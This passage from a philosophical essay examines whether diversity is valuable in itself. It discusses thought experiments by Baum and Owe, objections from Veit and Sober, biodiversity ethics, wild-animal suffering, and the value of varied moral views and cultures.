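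Their choice might reflect the objects' history, since these would be the last remains of human civilisation and one of each makes a better memorial than three cups. The value would then depend on a relation to something outside the capsule, as the value of Napoleon's hat does. Baum and Owe therefore replace the objects with a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, which have never existed before and can exist only inside the capsule. All anyone knows about them is that they differ. Baum and Owe still want one of each, and would hope for the same result if a random process filled the capsule. They conclude "with confidence" that, by their own intuitions, diversity is valuable in itself in at least some cases.

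Their confidence seems a little too high, because someone could still prefer a mixed set of the made-up objects as a hedge. If blarghs might be worthless, a capsule with three of them might hold nothing of value, so a mixed set is safer. The expected value is the same either way, since nobody has a reason to think one kind better than another, but a cautious person would pick the mixed set even if they didn't care about diversity. Leaving the selection to chance doesn't help, because a cautious person would still hope for a mixed set. A better version would stipulate that a blargh, a criftula and a dombit are equally good.

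Baum and Owe extend their verdict to living things and to people, provided the passengers' lives would go equally well whoever else was aboard. They even extend it to bank robbers. The legal scholar Patrick Shin had argued that caring about the racial diversity of a gang of violent robbers would be absurd, and that racial diversity therefore matters only in certain settings, such as education. Baum and Owe answer that if three robbers were to be the universe's only survivors, a racially diverse three would be better. They struggle only with the case of the three people in agony.

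The second thought experiment tests whether diversity is still good in very large amounts. In it, a box maximises the diversity of whatever someone puts inside, such as a rainforest or a galaxy, and changes nothing else about the contents. Baum and Owe are drawn to the view that if diversity is good, more of it must be better, but also to the view that beyond some point a world becomes a disjointed mess. They lean towards "more is better", though they say their intuitions don't give a definitive answer. But they would fill a space for 100 objects with 80 to 90 types rather than 100, so that some types were common and others rare.

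Baum and Owe give three reasons to distrust the preference for a happy medium. Too much diversity damages ecosystems and societies, and people may be unable to set that harm aside. The preference may be mainly aesthetic, like the preference for paintings that are neither plain nor cluttered. And human minds may be unable to grasp so much complexity. The first two reasons could also count against the preference for diversity in the capsule, because people may be unable to ignore how often diversity is useful, and a mixed set may just look nicer. Baum and Owe can't fairly apply these doubts to only one of the two intuitions.

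In the third thought experiment, a genie will rearrange the entire universe into whatever is morally best. For someone who values only welfare, that might mean a monoculture, with one arrangement of matter repeated everywhere. The two authors disagree about this case. One would use diversity only as a tie-breaker, while the other would give it a small weight.

Giving diversity even a small weight, rather than using it only to break ties, can change what should fill the whole universe. Suppose the tiled universe scores 100 for welfare and 0 for diversity, and a varied one scores 99 for welfare and 100 for diversity. Someone who uses diversity only as a tie-breaker must choose the tiled universe, even if the varied one scores 99.99 for welfare. Exact ties between whole universes would probably be rare, so in practice this person would nearly always choose whichever had the most welfare. Someone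 who gives a unit of diversity 2 per cent of the weight of a unit of welfare would choose the varied universe, by 101 to 100, but not if its welfare fell below 98. Such a small weight doesn't make the tiled universe a catastrophe, however.

Both authors think diversity shouldn't count for much when other values are at stake, but they list this among their less certain findings. Mosquera (2015), in *The Harm They Inflict When Values Conflict*, takes a similar view of policies that promote diversity in ecosystems. She argues that diversity is valuable but harm to individuals can outweigh it.

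### Counting a benefit twice

The most common objection to these thought experiments is that people don't really accept the stated welfare levels. When they compare a varied world with a world of copies, they imagine living among the copies, feel how dull it would be, and rate that world lower. But the welfare levels already account for any boredom, so this counts the same harm twice. According to this objection, anyone who truly believed that the copies were just as happy would stop preferring the varied world.

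In *The Saturation View: Some Responses* (2026), MacAskill asks people who don't share his preference for variety to imagine choosing between a very long life with a wide range of wonderful experiences and one that only repeats the single best experience. He thinks many people would choose variety even with boredom set aside. Critics reply that nobody can set boredom aside, because every pleasure we know fades with repetition and we have no idea what an endlessly fresh one would be like.

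One reader suggested a test that doesn't depend on imagining this. Suppose you can have an amazing experience or a slightly less amazing one, and you wouldn't remember having had either before. The reader would pick the more amazing one, just as a film would be as enjoyable the twentieth time if you had forgotten the first nineteen. This test removes boredom, but it involves only a single evening, so it can't show whether someone would prefer a varied series to a uniform one. A better test would be to choose a thousand evenings in advance, knowing that you will forget each one by the next morning. Anyone who still wanted some variety would want it for a reason other than avoiding boredom.

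The capsule of cups, balls and shoes contains no minds, so there is no welfare to count twice. But a subtler form of the objection still applies. People have found mixed sets useful all their lives, and may go on liking them out of habit when they are no longer useful. Forethought's draft calls this a misfire. It is hard to rule out, because habit and sound judgement would produce the same preference in the capsule case. But many things people value can be explained in a similar way. Evolution may have made us enjoy company because company helped our ancestors survive, yet few people conclude that friendship is good only for survival. The habit explanation is a reason to trust the intuition about mixed sets less, but it does not show that the intuition is wrong.

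If we do manage to hold everyone's welfare fixed, any remaining loss is not a loss to anybody. *The reified referent*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that counting such a loss treats a collection as if it had interests of its own. You and a friend are both real, but the pair of you is not a third individual whose interests count. The objection works against the claim that a lack of diversity harms the universe. It is weaker against the claim that one universe is better than another, unless we already assume that nothing can be better without being better for someone.

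### Whether the preference is a matter of taste

A liking for diversity may be aesthetic. The philosopher George Sher dismisses arguments that social diversity is valuable in itself as expressions of personal taste, which he thinks have no place in a moral argument. Baum and Owe reply that the same complaint would apply to every claim that something is valuable in itself, and so would rule out much of moral philosophy. But someone can reject some of these claims as taste without rejecting them all. They can accept the intuition that agony is bad and still think that preferring a cup, a ball and a shoe to three cups is a matter of taste, like preferring a mixed bunch of flowers.

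Schwitzgebel tries to separate the two kinds of value. He agrees that diversity is beautiful but says aesthetic value needs a spectator, at least an imaginary one, whose appreciation is the point. When he considers what to hope for on a planet we will never see, he doesn't think the value of its diversity depends on how a spectator would react. Moore's example of an unseen beautiful world suggests a different answer. If beauty can make a world better when nobody will ever see it, diversity could be valuable in itself because it is beautiful.

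That answer has a drawback, because beauty and diversity don't always go together. A colonnade is beautiful partly because its columns are all alike, and a rubbish dump can contain more kinds of object than a museum. If diversity matters only for its beauty, a beautifully arranged universe of copies might be as good as a varied one. Anyone who thinks such a universe would lack something must value more than beauty. Of the three thought experiments, the one about the blarghs comes closest to testing whether people do, since nobody knows what blarghs look like.

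### Whose intuitions count

Even if the thought experiments isolate the right thing, the conclusions rest on two people's reactions. Baum and Owe describe themselves as "two interdisciplinary researchers at a catastrophic risk think tank" for whom foundational philosophy is unusual work, though both have some background in moral philosophy. They expect their intuitions are not unusual, but they did not survey anyone. They also disagree about the genie experiment, which matters most for deciding what to do.

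Other writers have reached similar conclusions in different ways. Livermore argues that diversity of experience is valuable, and Schwitzgebel and MacAskill each defend a version of the claim. But people who choose to write about diversity may be more likely than others to value it, and MacAskill reports that some of his readers think a world of copies would be the best possible future. The isolation test doesn't guarantee agreement either. When Moore applied it, he found that "by far the most valuable things" were certain states of consciousness, such as the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. He thought this so obvious that it might seem a platitude. On that ranking, three unseen objects in a capsule could have little value whether or not they differed.

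Some people who call diversity intrinsically valuable defend it by pointing to its effects. The education writer Stephen Downes says he has made an argument similar to Schwitzgebel's, and he endorses the statement that diversity is intrinsically valuable. He then gives a reason he calls more pragmatic, that a world where everyone valued the same things would be static. That is a reason to value diversity as a source of change. He would count as a supporter in a survey that only asked whether diversity is "valuable in itself". To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to ask whether people would still want diversity once it had stopped producing anything.

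### Veit's denial

The philosopher Walter Veit rejects the whole approach. In an essay answering Schwitzgebel, he denies that diversity is valuable in itself and objects that it is too easy to take whatever we happen to value and declare it intrinsically valuable, or good whether or not anyone values it. Veit draws on David Hume's idea that we project our feelings onto external objects and mistake them for features of the world. On this view, a thought experiment can show what people value but not that they are right to value it. Schwitzgebel partly concedes this, writing that he has not argued for his view but only stated it vividly, in the hope that readers already accept it.

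Several of Veit's readers defended diversity by pointing to biology. The immune system, for example, produces random variation before it meets a germ, then multiplies whatever works. One reader suggested that value in itself and usefulness can't be separated in such systems, because they could not function without variation. But variation that a system needs is still a means to making it work. If the immune system could defeat every germ with one kind of cell, this argument would give no reason to want a second kind.

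Another reply, from a reader, is that values can be real without existing independently of minds. Humans reliably respond to life, complexity and variation, perhaps because these things helped their ancestors, and the reader thinks values can arise from such stable features of living creatures. Morrow (2024), in *Toward a consensus on the intrinsic value of biodiversity*, allows for a similar position. She distinguishes strong conceptions of intrinsic value, which require either moral standing or a strongly objective kind of value, from a weak conception that is neutral on both. She thinks biodiversity probably lacks both kinds of strong value but plausibly has the weak kind.

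Veit's doubts also extend far beyond diversity. In a Sentientism interview titled *Maybe moral systems are harmful!*, he compares moral systems to religion, saying people use both to divide us. In discussion of his essay, he allows only that suffering, and probably pleasure, come closest to having intrinsic value. If nothing is good independently of what anyone values, then neither is the happiness of a world of copies, and Veit's argument gives no reason to prefer that world to a varied one. A critic who wanted to use the argument against diversity alone would have to show that the intuition in favour of happiness is more trustworthy than the one in favour of diversity. That may well be possible, since almost everyone cares about their own happiness, while far fewer people have any view about what should go in the capsule.

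## Whether a variety of species is good in itself

Many people are sorry when a species dies out, even one they would never have seen. This is partly because people depend on wild species for food, medicine and much else, but some species have no known use. In *Duties to Endangered Species*, the environmental philosopher Rolston (1995) gives the example of the tidal shore beggar's-tick, a rare plant that differs little from its common relatives, which are weeds. He writes that its extinction "might be good riddance" so far as humans are concerned, but he still thinks people ought not to wipe out such a plant.

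Usefulness is also a poor reason to protect the total number of species on Earth. In *A Scale Problem with the Ecosystem Services Argument for Protecting Biodiversity*, Morrow (2022) points out that services such as clean water depend on the species in each place, and that the total could fall without any place having fewer species than before, if every place came to have the same ones.

### The last man

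In *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic*, Routley (1973) imagined the last man on Earth spending his remaining days killing every animal and plant he can find. The killing can be painless, and no human will be left to use or miss what he destroys. Routley thought that the man does wrong, and that traditional Western ethics, which he accused of "human chauvinism", could not explain why. He argued that to condemn the man, we have to give nonhuman things a value of their own.

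The last man destroys individual lives, species, ecosystems and variety together, so the case can't show which of them matters. Someone who cares only about individual animals can object that he cuts short lives that were going well. Someone else may just think he has a bad character. Rolston considers this appeal to character as an explanation of what is wrong with causing extinctions in general. He replies that destroying something worthless need not be wrong, so the fault in a vandal's character must depend on some value in what he destroys. That seems too quick, because a man who spent his last days stabbing lifelike dolls would also seem to have something wrong with him, even if the dolls were worthless.

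Narrower versions of the last man case are better tests of whether variety matters in itself. Suppose the last man is going to kill a million beetles, all with equally good lives. He can kill every member of one species, or spread the killing across a hundred common species that will all survive. Anyone who thinks the first choice is worse must care about something beyond the individual beetles. Now suppose he must wipe out one of two species, one with dozens of close relatives and the other with none. If each species has the same value, it doesn't matter which he picks, but if diversity has value, he should spare the one without close relatives.

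### Species, ecosystems or diversity

People who say that biodiversity has intrinsic value often don't distinguish these possibilities. Soulé (1985), in *What Is Conservation Biology?*, set out the founding assumptions of a new science devoted to protecting species, including four value judgements: that the diversity of organisms is good, that ecological complexity is good, that evolution is good, and that biotic diversity has intrinsic value, whatever its uses. Soulé doesn't argue for the first, which he says "cannot be tested or proven". He calls the last the most fundamental, but explains it by saying that species have value in themselves, because of their evolutionary heritage and potential or even just because they exist. This is a claim about each species, so it implies that a world with more species contains more value, but not that twenty species of beetle are worth less than twenty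 species from across the animal kingdom.

Rolston is more explicit that the value belongs to species. He thinks of a species as a line of descent that passes through individual organisms and outlasts them. When one rhododendron dies, another replaces it, but when *Rhododendron chapmanii*, a rare species of the southeastern United States, dies out, a line many millennia old ends and cannot be continued. He calls this "superkilling". He thinks only extinctions that humans cause are wrong. A natural extinction usually makes room for new species, and he compares it to death from natural causes, and human-caused extinction to murder. He allows exceptions for pests and disease organisms, and he denies that rarity is valuable as such, since we are glad that some diseases are rare.

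This view needs species to be real units, and biologists don't agree on how to draw their boundaries. Botanists disagree, for example, over whether two rare mallows in Illinois and Virginia are one species or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a comparison of 89 studies in which defining species by shared ancestry, instead of by the ability to interbreed, raised the number of species by nearly half and the number of mammal species by 87 per cent. If each species has its own value, the new definition nearly doubles the number of valuable mammal species although no animal has changed. Rolston answers that species are like mountains, which are real even though their edges are vague. But vague edges make mountains hard to count. This is less of a problem for someone who values diversity, because newly separated species are close relatives and add little to a measure that allows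 for similarity.

In *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, Morrow gives another reason to distinguish the value of species from the value of their variety. A species can disappear from one wood but survive elsewhere. The wood is then less diverse, but no species has gone extinct, so there is nothing to regret if extinction is the only loss that matters.

Other philosophers place the value in whole natural systems. Arne Næss, who founded the deep ecology movement, counted the richness and diversity of life as values in themselves, but as part of a larger ideal of nature realising its potential. Peter Miller held that natural systems are valuable for their "richness", which includes unity as well as variety, and Gregory Mikkelson developed this idea. Baum and Owe object that in such theories, diversity is only an essential part of a valuable whole. They note that a diversity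 of silverware is an essential part of a formal dining room, but this gives it no intrinsic value unless formal dining rooms have intrinsic value. These theories therefore give a reason to protect a varied forest, but no general reason to want variety.

The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out an argument that diversity itself is valuable. If every living thing is valuable in itself, and a world with more kinds of good thing is better than a world with fewer, then a greater variety of life is better. Critics usually attack the first premise by asking what we owe to a tapeworm. The second premise matters more here because it would also apply to happy minds. The encyclopedia supports it by noting that people often prefer an assortment of good things to a larger collection of one kind. If that preference survived careful reflection in many times and cultures, it says, diversity in good things would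 itself be good. Nobody has shown that the preference would survive, and Veit would deny that its survival could prove anything about value.

### Sober's objection

In 1986 the philosopher Elliott Sober raised a problem for basing conservation on the value of diversity. If the only reason to save a species, apart from its uses, is that it adds to the variety of life, then each of the world's millions of species adds very little, and a modest benefit could outweigh its loss. But many environmentalists think that losing even one species is grave. They must therefore value something besides diversity, or stop thinking that every extinction is grave.

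American law gives single species this kind of importance. In a case about the snail darter, a small fish whose protection blocked a dam, the US Supreme Court found that Congress meant endangered species to have "the highest of priorities". If the fish mattered only for its share of the world's diversity, it would be hard to justify giving up a dam to protect it.

An environmentalist might reply that if people ignore each small loss, they will end up losing everything. But even if many small losses add up to a disaster, that doesn't show how near it is. *The Value of Biodiversity*, a university course page on Sober's essay, gives his answer that we might be far from the disaster, partway there or close to it. Someone who valued only diversity could accept the first few extinctions and object to later ones, because each species adds more to diversity when fewer remain.

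Sober's objection also has consequences for mass extinctions. Suppose there are five million equally distinctive species. If the value of diversity is proportional to the number of species, losing one destroys a five-millionth of that value and losing a fifth of them destroys 20 per cent. But most people who value variety think it has diminishing returns. If its value rises with the logarithm of the number of species, losing a fifth destroys only about 1.4 per cent of the value, and losing half destroys about 4.5 per cent. Real species are not equally distinctive, so the loss would be larger if whole branches of the evolutionary tree disappeared. Still, anyone who thinks a mass extinction would destroy much of the value of life's diversity can't also think that returns diminish this steeply.

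The objection doesn't show that diversity has no value. Baum and Owe reply that they never claimed it was the only thing of value, and that the objection shows only that some environmentalists also value other things, such as species. A small share of something valuable can also be worth a lot. One person is about one eight-billionth of humanity, and nobody thinks a death is trivial for that reason. But we care about that person for their own sake, whereas someone who values only diversity cares about a species for what it adds to total diversity. On this view, a single extinction would be grave only if the diversity of life as a whole were worth an enormous amount.

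Sober himself proposed that species and ecosystems have aesthetic value. This would explain why one extinction can matter even when millions of other species remain, just as burning a Vermeer is unacceptable however many other paintings exist. He hoped to avoid theories that give value to whole systems, but Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, thinks this attempt runs into difficulties. The proposal also fits some species better than others. The beggar's-tick has much less aesthetic appeal than a Vermeer, and most of the world's beetle species, if they die out, will do so before anyone has looked at them.

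### Too much biodiversity

The philosopher Katie McShane doubts that more diversity is always better. She imagines a world with so many kinds of things, so different from one another, that nature has little unity or cohesion. Baum and Owe reply, as they did about the box that maximises diversity, that the obvious harm is damage to ecosystems, which we have to set aside when asking whether diversity is good in itself.

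Their answer is right about most real cases, such as releasing hundreds of foreign species into a lake. It won't persuade someone who agrees with Miller that unity is part of what makes nature valuable, because that person would find the jumbled world worse even if all its ecosystems were healthy. But Miller thinks a world can have too little variety as well as too much, so McShane's worry doesn't justify a uniform world.

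### A weaker kind of intrinsic value

Morrow thinks part of the dispute arises because people confuse the strong kinds of intrinsic value with the weak kind. She argues that biodiversity almost certainly lacks moral standing because it is a property of an area, as age structure is a property of a town. We can have duties to the people of a town without having any to its age structure. Weak intrinsic value requires only that something be "valuable or valued" for reasons other than its usefulness. A painting can have this kind of value without having interests, and people can accept it whether or not they think values are objective.

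Morrow makes a cumulative case that biodiversity has intrinsic value. Biodiversity is complex, irreplaceable, beautiful and interesting, and we often associate these features with intrinsic value. Many people also sincerely believe that it has such value, and Morrow argues that we should act on a widespread belief of this kind unless there is something objectionable about it. She gives three reasons. Caring about the variety of life seems admirable. Neglecting something valuable is a moral mistake, whereas protecting something worthless may only waste money. And public decisions already take account of many contested values, from national symbols to traditional beliefs, so excluding this one would be unfair.

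The argument about moral mistakes is the least convincing. Overvaluing biodiversity can also be a moral mistake, because money spent on a worthless cause could have saved lives. Morrow accepts that we should weigh the costs of conservation and that intrinsic value does not justify unlimited spending. The argument from fairness is stronger, but it shows only that people who value biodiversity deserve a hearing. By the same argument, people who valued uniformity would deserve one too, if there were enough of them and their view did no harm.

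The argument also needs evidence about what people believe. Morrow relies on conversations with students and acquaintances, survey data on conservation biologists, and official statements such as the UN convention. Baum and Owe also cite the convention, along with moral psychology research by Berry and colleagues (2018) and several scientists' commentaries. Conservation biologists chose careers protecting species, so they are a poor guide to what everyone else believes. Soulé instead cites the popularity of American zoos and national parks, which in the 1980s had over 100 million and over 200 million visitors a year respectively. He thinks a liking for variety probably explains part of this. But people may go to see particular attractions, such as elephants and waterfalls, rather than variety. A useful survey would have to ask people whether they would miss a thousand species of beetle if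 elephants were safe.

Donald Maier, another philosopher, draws a different conclusion from the idea that value depends on what people care about. He argues that people's values depend on the world they grow up in, so future generations who grow up with few species will not miss having more. Morrow replies that the same reasoning would support any choice, because people who grew up among many species would come to value those. That is a good answer to anyone who uses Maier's argument to excuse extinctions, but it gives no reason to prefer the world with more species either. If things are valuable only because people value them, someone who regrets a uniform but contented future must be judging it by present values, and people living then could ask why those values should count for more than their own.

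### Wild-animal suffering

Many philosophers hold that only individuals who can feel have moral standing, and Morrow tentatively agrees. Some people go further and think that nothing matters except how individual lives go. On that view, the number of species doesn't matter in itself, and there may even be a reason to want fewer. Many animals produce thousands of young, most of which soon die from hunger, disease or predators. If these short lives contain more pain than pleasure, a rainforest could be worse than a dull meadow with a few contented grazing animals. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued that the suffering predators cause gives us a reason to let some predatory species die out, if we could do it without causing greater harm.

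Soulé responded by keeping the two subjects apart. He writes that a biologist who finds an abandoned fledgling sees natural selection at work and knows that rescuing the bird does nothing for conservation. He adds that evolution in nature could not proceed without the suffering caused by hunger, disease and predation. This explains why a conservationist might leave the fledgling alone, but it doesn't show that the variety evolution produces is worth the suffering. Someone deciding what to do with a real forest has to consider the two questions together.

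Livermore weighs the value of variety against the prevention of suffering. He thinks only beings with experiences matter, so unlike Moore he sees no moral difference between a beautiful world and an ugly one if both are uninhabited. But he also thinks that a greater variety of experiences makes a world better. He imagines a programme to manage nature, in which prey animals would be given humane contraception and predators would eat a high-protein vegetarian diet and chase toys that feel no pain. The programme would prevent a great deal of suffering, but it might also leave wild animals half domesticated, with less varied lives. Livermore thinks this could be a reason to spend the money on better conditions for farm animals instead, even if managing nature prevented more suffering per dollar.

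Whether this reason is strong enough to decide the choice depends on how much managing nature costs. In Livermore's example, better farm conditions prevent one unit of suffering for every $1,000. If managing nature costs $800 a unit, the same $1,000 prevents 1.25 units, so the variety that the programme destroys must be worth more than a quarter of a unit for the farm to be the better choice. If managing nature costs $100 a unit, $1,000 prevents ten units, and the variety must be worth more than nine. Someone who gives diversity only a small weight would therefore object to the programme at $800 a unit but accept it at $100.

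Other opponents of such programmes argue that respect for wild animals requires us to let them lead their own lives. That may be a good objection, but it does not depend on the value of diversity, since it would apply equally to a plain with only one species.

The philosopher Simon James offers a way to value species while holding that experience is what matters. As Livermore reports, James holds that some of the value of a rare species is "lifeworld value", which comes from its unique way of experiencing the world. When the last bat of a certain kind dies, nothing will perceive the world in quite that way again. On this view, each remaining member of an endangered species is more valuable than a similar member of a common one because it helps preserve its species' way of experiencing the world. James hasn't endorsed Livermore's broader claim that diversity of experience is good.

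This argument covers fewer species than most conservationists would like. It gives no reason to save a plant unless the plant affects the experiences of animals, so the case for saving Rolston's rhododendron and beggar's-tick would depend on their effects on admirers or insects. Two frog species that differ mainly in their skin markings may experience the world almost identically, in which case losing one would hardly matter. The argument also doesn't settle the question about suffering. If a species' unique way of experiencing the world consists mostly of fear and hunger, its uniqueness seems a weak reason to preserve it.

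### New and revived species

Another way to find out what people value in a species is to ask whether a manufactured one would make up for its loss. Suppose a species of frog dies out and engineers design a new frog that is as different from every other living thing as the old one was. The new frog would restore the lost diversity but not the old frog's history, and theories of what makes a species valuable differ on whether that is enough.

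The bioethicist Joachim Boldt gives two explanations of why biodiversity might be valuable in itself. If it is valuable because it inspires awe, he argues, we have a reason to protect existing species but not to create new ones with biotechnology. If it is valuable because living things are our kin, we could have a reason to do both. Baum and Owe reply that neither explanation gives a reason to value diversity in general. They argue that awe depends on an observer, so it isn't intrinsic to the diversity, and that many diverse things, such as cups and shoes, have no kinship with one another.

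Livermore is much more welcoming to new species. He thinks the boundaries between species matter only to the extent that they mark different kinds of experience, and he attaches no special value to the species that happen to exist now. He therefore thinks the value of variety gives us a reason to revive lost species and to create new forms of life, and even artificial minds if machines can have experiences. Biologists may never rebuild a lost genome exactly, but they could create an animal that closely resembles the original, and Livermore thinks a close resemblance in experience would be enough. He adds that these technologies could be dangerous, and that the value of variety doesn't show that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

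Rolston would probably see the new frog as a poor replacement. He values the evolutionary process that produced the old one, and the new frog's ancestors never took part in it. A revived species is a harder case for him, because its genes would carry a record of that process even though the lineage had been broken. He would at least want it to live in the wild. He complains that zoos keep a collection of individuals but cut the species off from the habitat that shaped it.

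The theories give these answers about the new frog:

| What is valuable | Does the new frog make up for the old one? |
|---|---|
| Diversity as such | Yes, if it is as different from everything else |
| The line of descent | No |
| The richness of the ecosystem | Only if it fits into the ecosystem as well |
| Variety of experience | Yes, if its experiences are as distinctive and as good |

Soulé's postulates support different conclusions about the new frog. If a species has value because of its long heritage, the new frog has little, but if mere existence is enough, it has as much as any other species. His remarks on gardens suggest that he would not be satisfied with the new frog. He notes that many cities contain more kinds of tree than the habitat they replaced, but visitors find the same roses, citrus trees and bougainvilleas in Sydney, Athens and San Diego, so the world as a whole has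 become more uniform even though each garden is varied. Engineers could avoid that result by designing a different frog for every pond. Someone who still objected would have to name something other than variety that the old frogs had and the new ones lacked.

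## Whether a variety of preferences, moral views and cultures is good in itself

A population can lose variety while all its members survive, if they come to like and believe the same things. When the last admirer of an unfashionable composer changes her mind, a taste disappears, but she may enjoy music more than before. Anyone who thinks that a world of identical tastes, morals or customs would be worse therefore needs to explain what it would lack.

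### Tastes and individuality

The philosopher Alexander Nehamas wrote in 2002 that a world where everyone loved the same things would be "desperate" and "desolate", even if they all had good taste. In a passage quoted in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, he admits with some discomfort that a world where everyone liked Shakespeare, Titian or Bach for the same reasons seems to him no better than one where everyone watched *Baywatch*, a television drama about lifeguards.

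Nehamas also describes the uniform world as having no pleasure or interest, which makes it worse for the people in it. That reason no longer applies if they enjoy Bach as much as people now enjoy all their different kinds of music. According to Schwitzgebel, Nehamas also objects to uniformity because style and taste require originality and reflect what is distinctive about a person's life. But this makes uniformity a loss to each person, who has no taste of their own, and not a further loss to the group. The objection also depends on what originality means. If it means judging for yourself, a billion people could each discover Bach independently and all be original. If it means being unlike everyone else, your taste could lose its value because strangers on another planet share it, which is hard to believe.

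John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the best-known defence of individuality, takes its epigraph from the Prussian thinker Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wrote of the importance of "human development in its richest diversity". Humboldt held that everyone should aim to develop their powers fully, which requires freedom and a variety of situations. Since nobody can develop every power, he thought people also gain from living among others who have developed different ones. In this account, diversity is partly a condition of people's development and partly its result, because people with different gifts become more different when they are free. Humboldt's phrase may mean that he also valued diversity for its own sake, but his reasons mostly concern how it benefits each person.

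Mill more clearly valued diversity for its benefits. Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, reads him as valuing it because it leads to better ways of life. Mill wrote that differences between people show us how to combine the advantages of each and produce something better than either. He thought Europe's variety of characters and cultures had saved it from the stagnation he saw in China, and he feared that mass education, easier communication and growing trade would make people alike.

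Mill also welcomed the mixing of nationalities, as long as it softened extreme types and filled the gaps between them without wiping any out. This would add new types but make types less different from each other, so someone who wanted as much diversity as possible might have doubts about it. Mill had no such doubts, because he expected a mixed people to inherit the strengths of all its ancestors. His argument would give a society no reason to stay varied if it had nothing left to improve.

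### The distant planet

Schwitzgebel tries to exclude such benefits by imagining a planet hidden from us behind the galactic core and asking what we would hope for there. He expects us to prefer life to bare rock, and alien versions of rainforests and foxes to a planet of microbes. He also expects us to want some creatures who can make art, tell jokes and wonder where the stars came from. Finally, he thinks we would rather these creatures differed in some of their intellectual, aesthetic and ethical opinions than agreed on everything.

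The earlier choices involve more than variety. Foxes probably have experiences and microbes probably don't, so someone who cares only about welfare could make the same choices. Only the last choice is about diversity of opinion, and even there Schwitzgebel describes creatures who collaborate across deep disagreements, play together and explore new ways to live. He says that maximising happiness isn't his reason for hoping for this, but a reader may still favour it because it sounds enjoyable.

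Livermore describes a case that removes more of the benefits. A spacefaring society plans to send ships to other stars, each to start a permanent colony of about a million people. It can start every colony from copies of the same million embryos, or build fewer ships and give each colony its own founders. Livermore stipulates that the copying plan produces more total welfare, even after allowing for the risk that identical colonies will fail in the same way. The colonists also don't mind having near-duplicates elsewhere. He still thinks the unique colonies are better in one respect, because they contain more kinds of experience.

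People within a colony differ from one another as much under the copying plan as they would if each colony were unique, so nobody has to live in a dull society. But someone could prefer unique colonies because they offer different experiences, without caring whether the colonists disagree about ethics. To test whether moral diversity matters in itself, we could compare colonies whose people live equally good and equally varied lives, but have one moral code in the first case and many in the second. Variety seems much less appealing here, particularly if some of the codes are mistaken.

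### When some moral views are wrong

Schwitzgebel gives two reasons for valuing diversity in ethics as well. First, ethics is often indeterminate and full of tragic dilemmas, so there may be no single best answer for everyone to accept. Second, people's moral values are inseparable from their other values and ways of life. A philosophy professor, a civil rights lawyer, an athlete and a farmer will value different things, and he sees no point in separating out the moral values and requiring everyone to share them.

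The first reason supports allowing different answers to a dilemma, but it doesn't show that a mixture of answers is better than agreement on one of them. To show that, Schwitzgebel needs his general claim that diversity is good. The second reason supports differences in priorities better than differences in beliefs. The lawyer and the farmer can devote their lives to different things and still agree that both kinds of work are worthwhile and that slavery is wrong. It is sometimes unclear whether people differ in their way of life or in their moral beliefs, but a disagreement about slavery is clearly a difference in moral beliefs.

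A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay objected with a trolley case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pulls a lever that diverts it towards one. If there is no fact about which choice is right, we might like the idea of some people pulling the lever and others refusing. But if one choice is right, wanting a mixture means wanting some people to act wrongly. Suppose pulling the lever is right because it saves lives, and a thousand people each face this choice. A thousand people die if everyone pulls it and 1,400 die if a hundred refuse, so the variety of decisions would have to be worth 400 lives.

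Most mistaken moral views do less harm than that, and some never affect what anyone does. Factual errors can help show whether harmless errors add value. If everyone else knew that the Earth is round, a few people who sincerely thought it flat would add to the diversity of opinion. They might be amusing or keep astronomers alert, but it is hard to see how their error would otherwise improve the world. Schwitzgebel includes intellectual opinions in his hope for the planet, so he seems committed to saying that the error is valuable in itself. Someone who denies this, and who thinks there are moral facts too, should also deny that moral errors are valuable in themselves.

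The reader also asked whether valuing moral diversity is compatible with believing in moral facts. It can be, if the facts leave some questions open. The philosopher Amélie Rorty calls herself a "minimal realist". She thinks that some moral matters are determinate and others are not, although she finds it extremely difficult to say which are which. A realist of this kind can welcome diversity where there is no right answer, or where several ways of life are equally good. The reader similarly suggested a diversity of paths to happiness within moral limits. That would still allow a great deal of variety in how people live, with much less disagreement about what is right.

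### The division of moral labour

A world may even be better for containing people who do wrong. *Prankster's Ethics* (Egan and Weatherson, 2004) describes a society of moral saints with one exception, Sam, who throws pies at strangers for fun. Sam acts wrongly, because his amusement doesn't justify even the small harm of a pie in the face. But the pies prompt the saints to take precautions that will also protect them from worse people in future, and they give everyone something to argue about. Egan and Weatherson would choose the society with Sam even if they might be the ones hit. They would also welcome an occasional dinner guest who swears, as long as he does so spontaneously, because someone who swore for the good of the company would be tiresome.

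So a moral error need not make the world worse overall. But Sam improves the world through the effects of the pies. If the saints had nothing to guard against and nothing to learn from debating Sam, the pies would only make a mess. Egan and Weatherson say that diversity may also have intrinsic value, but they mostly discuss its usefulness.

Rorty (1992), in *The Advantages of Moral Diversity*, makes a broader case for living among people with different priorities. People's work affects what they notice. Police officers learn to watch for signs of crime, teachers for boredom or confusion on a student's face, and city planners for how people use a space. Rorty thinks people with such different outlooks can cooperate without agreeing on how to interpret or justify their principles, as long as they bring about a result that each of them values for their own reasons. She also thinks some principles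 are best left ambiguous. But she warns that unchecked diversity can lead to chaos, so people also need common principles and habits that keep their conflicts under control.

*Outline of “Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor”* (Nguyen and Bailey 2025), the draft paper that prompted Schwitzgebel's essay, goes further. It concerns cases where people disagree about the goal, rather than cases where they agree on a plan and divide the tasks. For example, one teacher thinks that a student who plagiarised deserves punishment, and another thinks the student deserves a conversation and a second chance. Nguyen, who wrote the outline, suggests that a community may do best with some people of each kind.

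Nguyen and Bailey's favourite argument for having a variety of moral temperaments, rather than everyone being strict or forgiving as the situation requires, is that some temperaments interfere with each other. Someone who is quick to feel anger at injustice is slower to notice reasons for sympathy, so one person can't easily be both a fierce campaigner and a patient listener. It is also easier to find the right person when people specialise. As a student, Nguyen had one adviser who adjusted criticism to his mood and another who was always blunt, so he knew which to visit for comfort and which for the truth about a paper.

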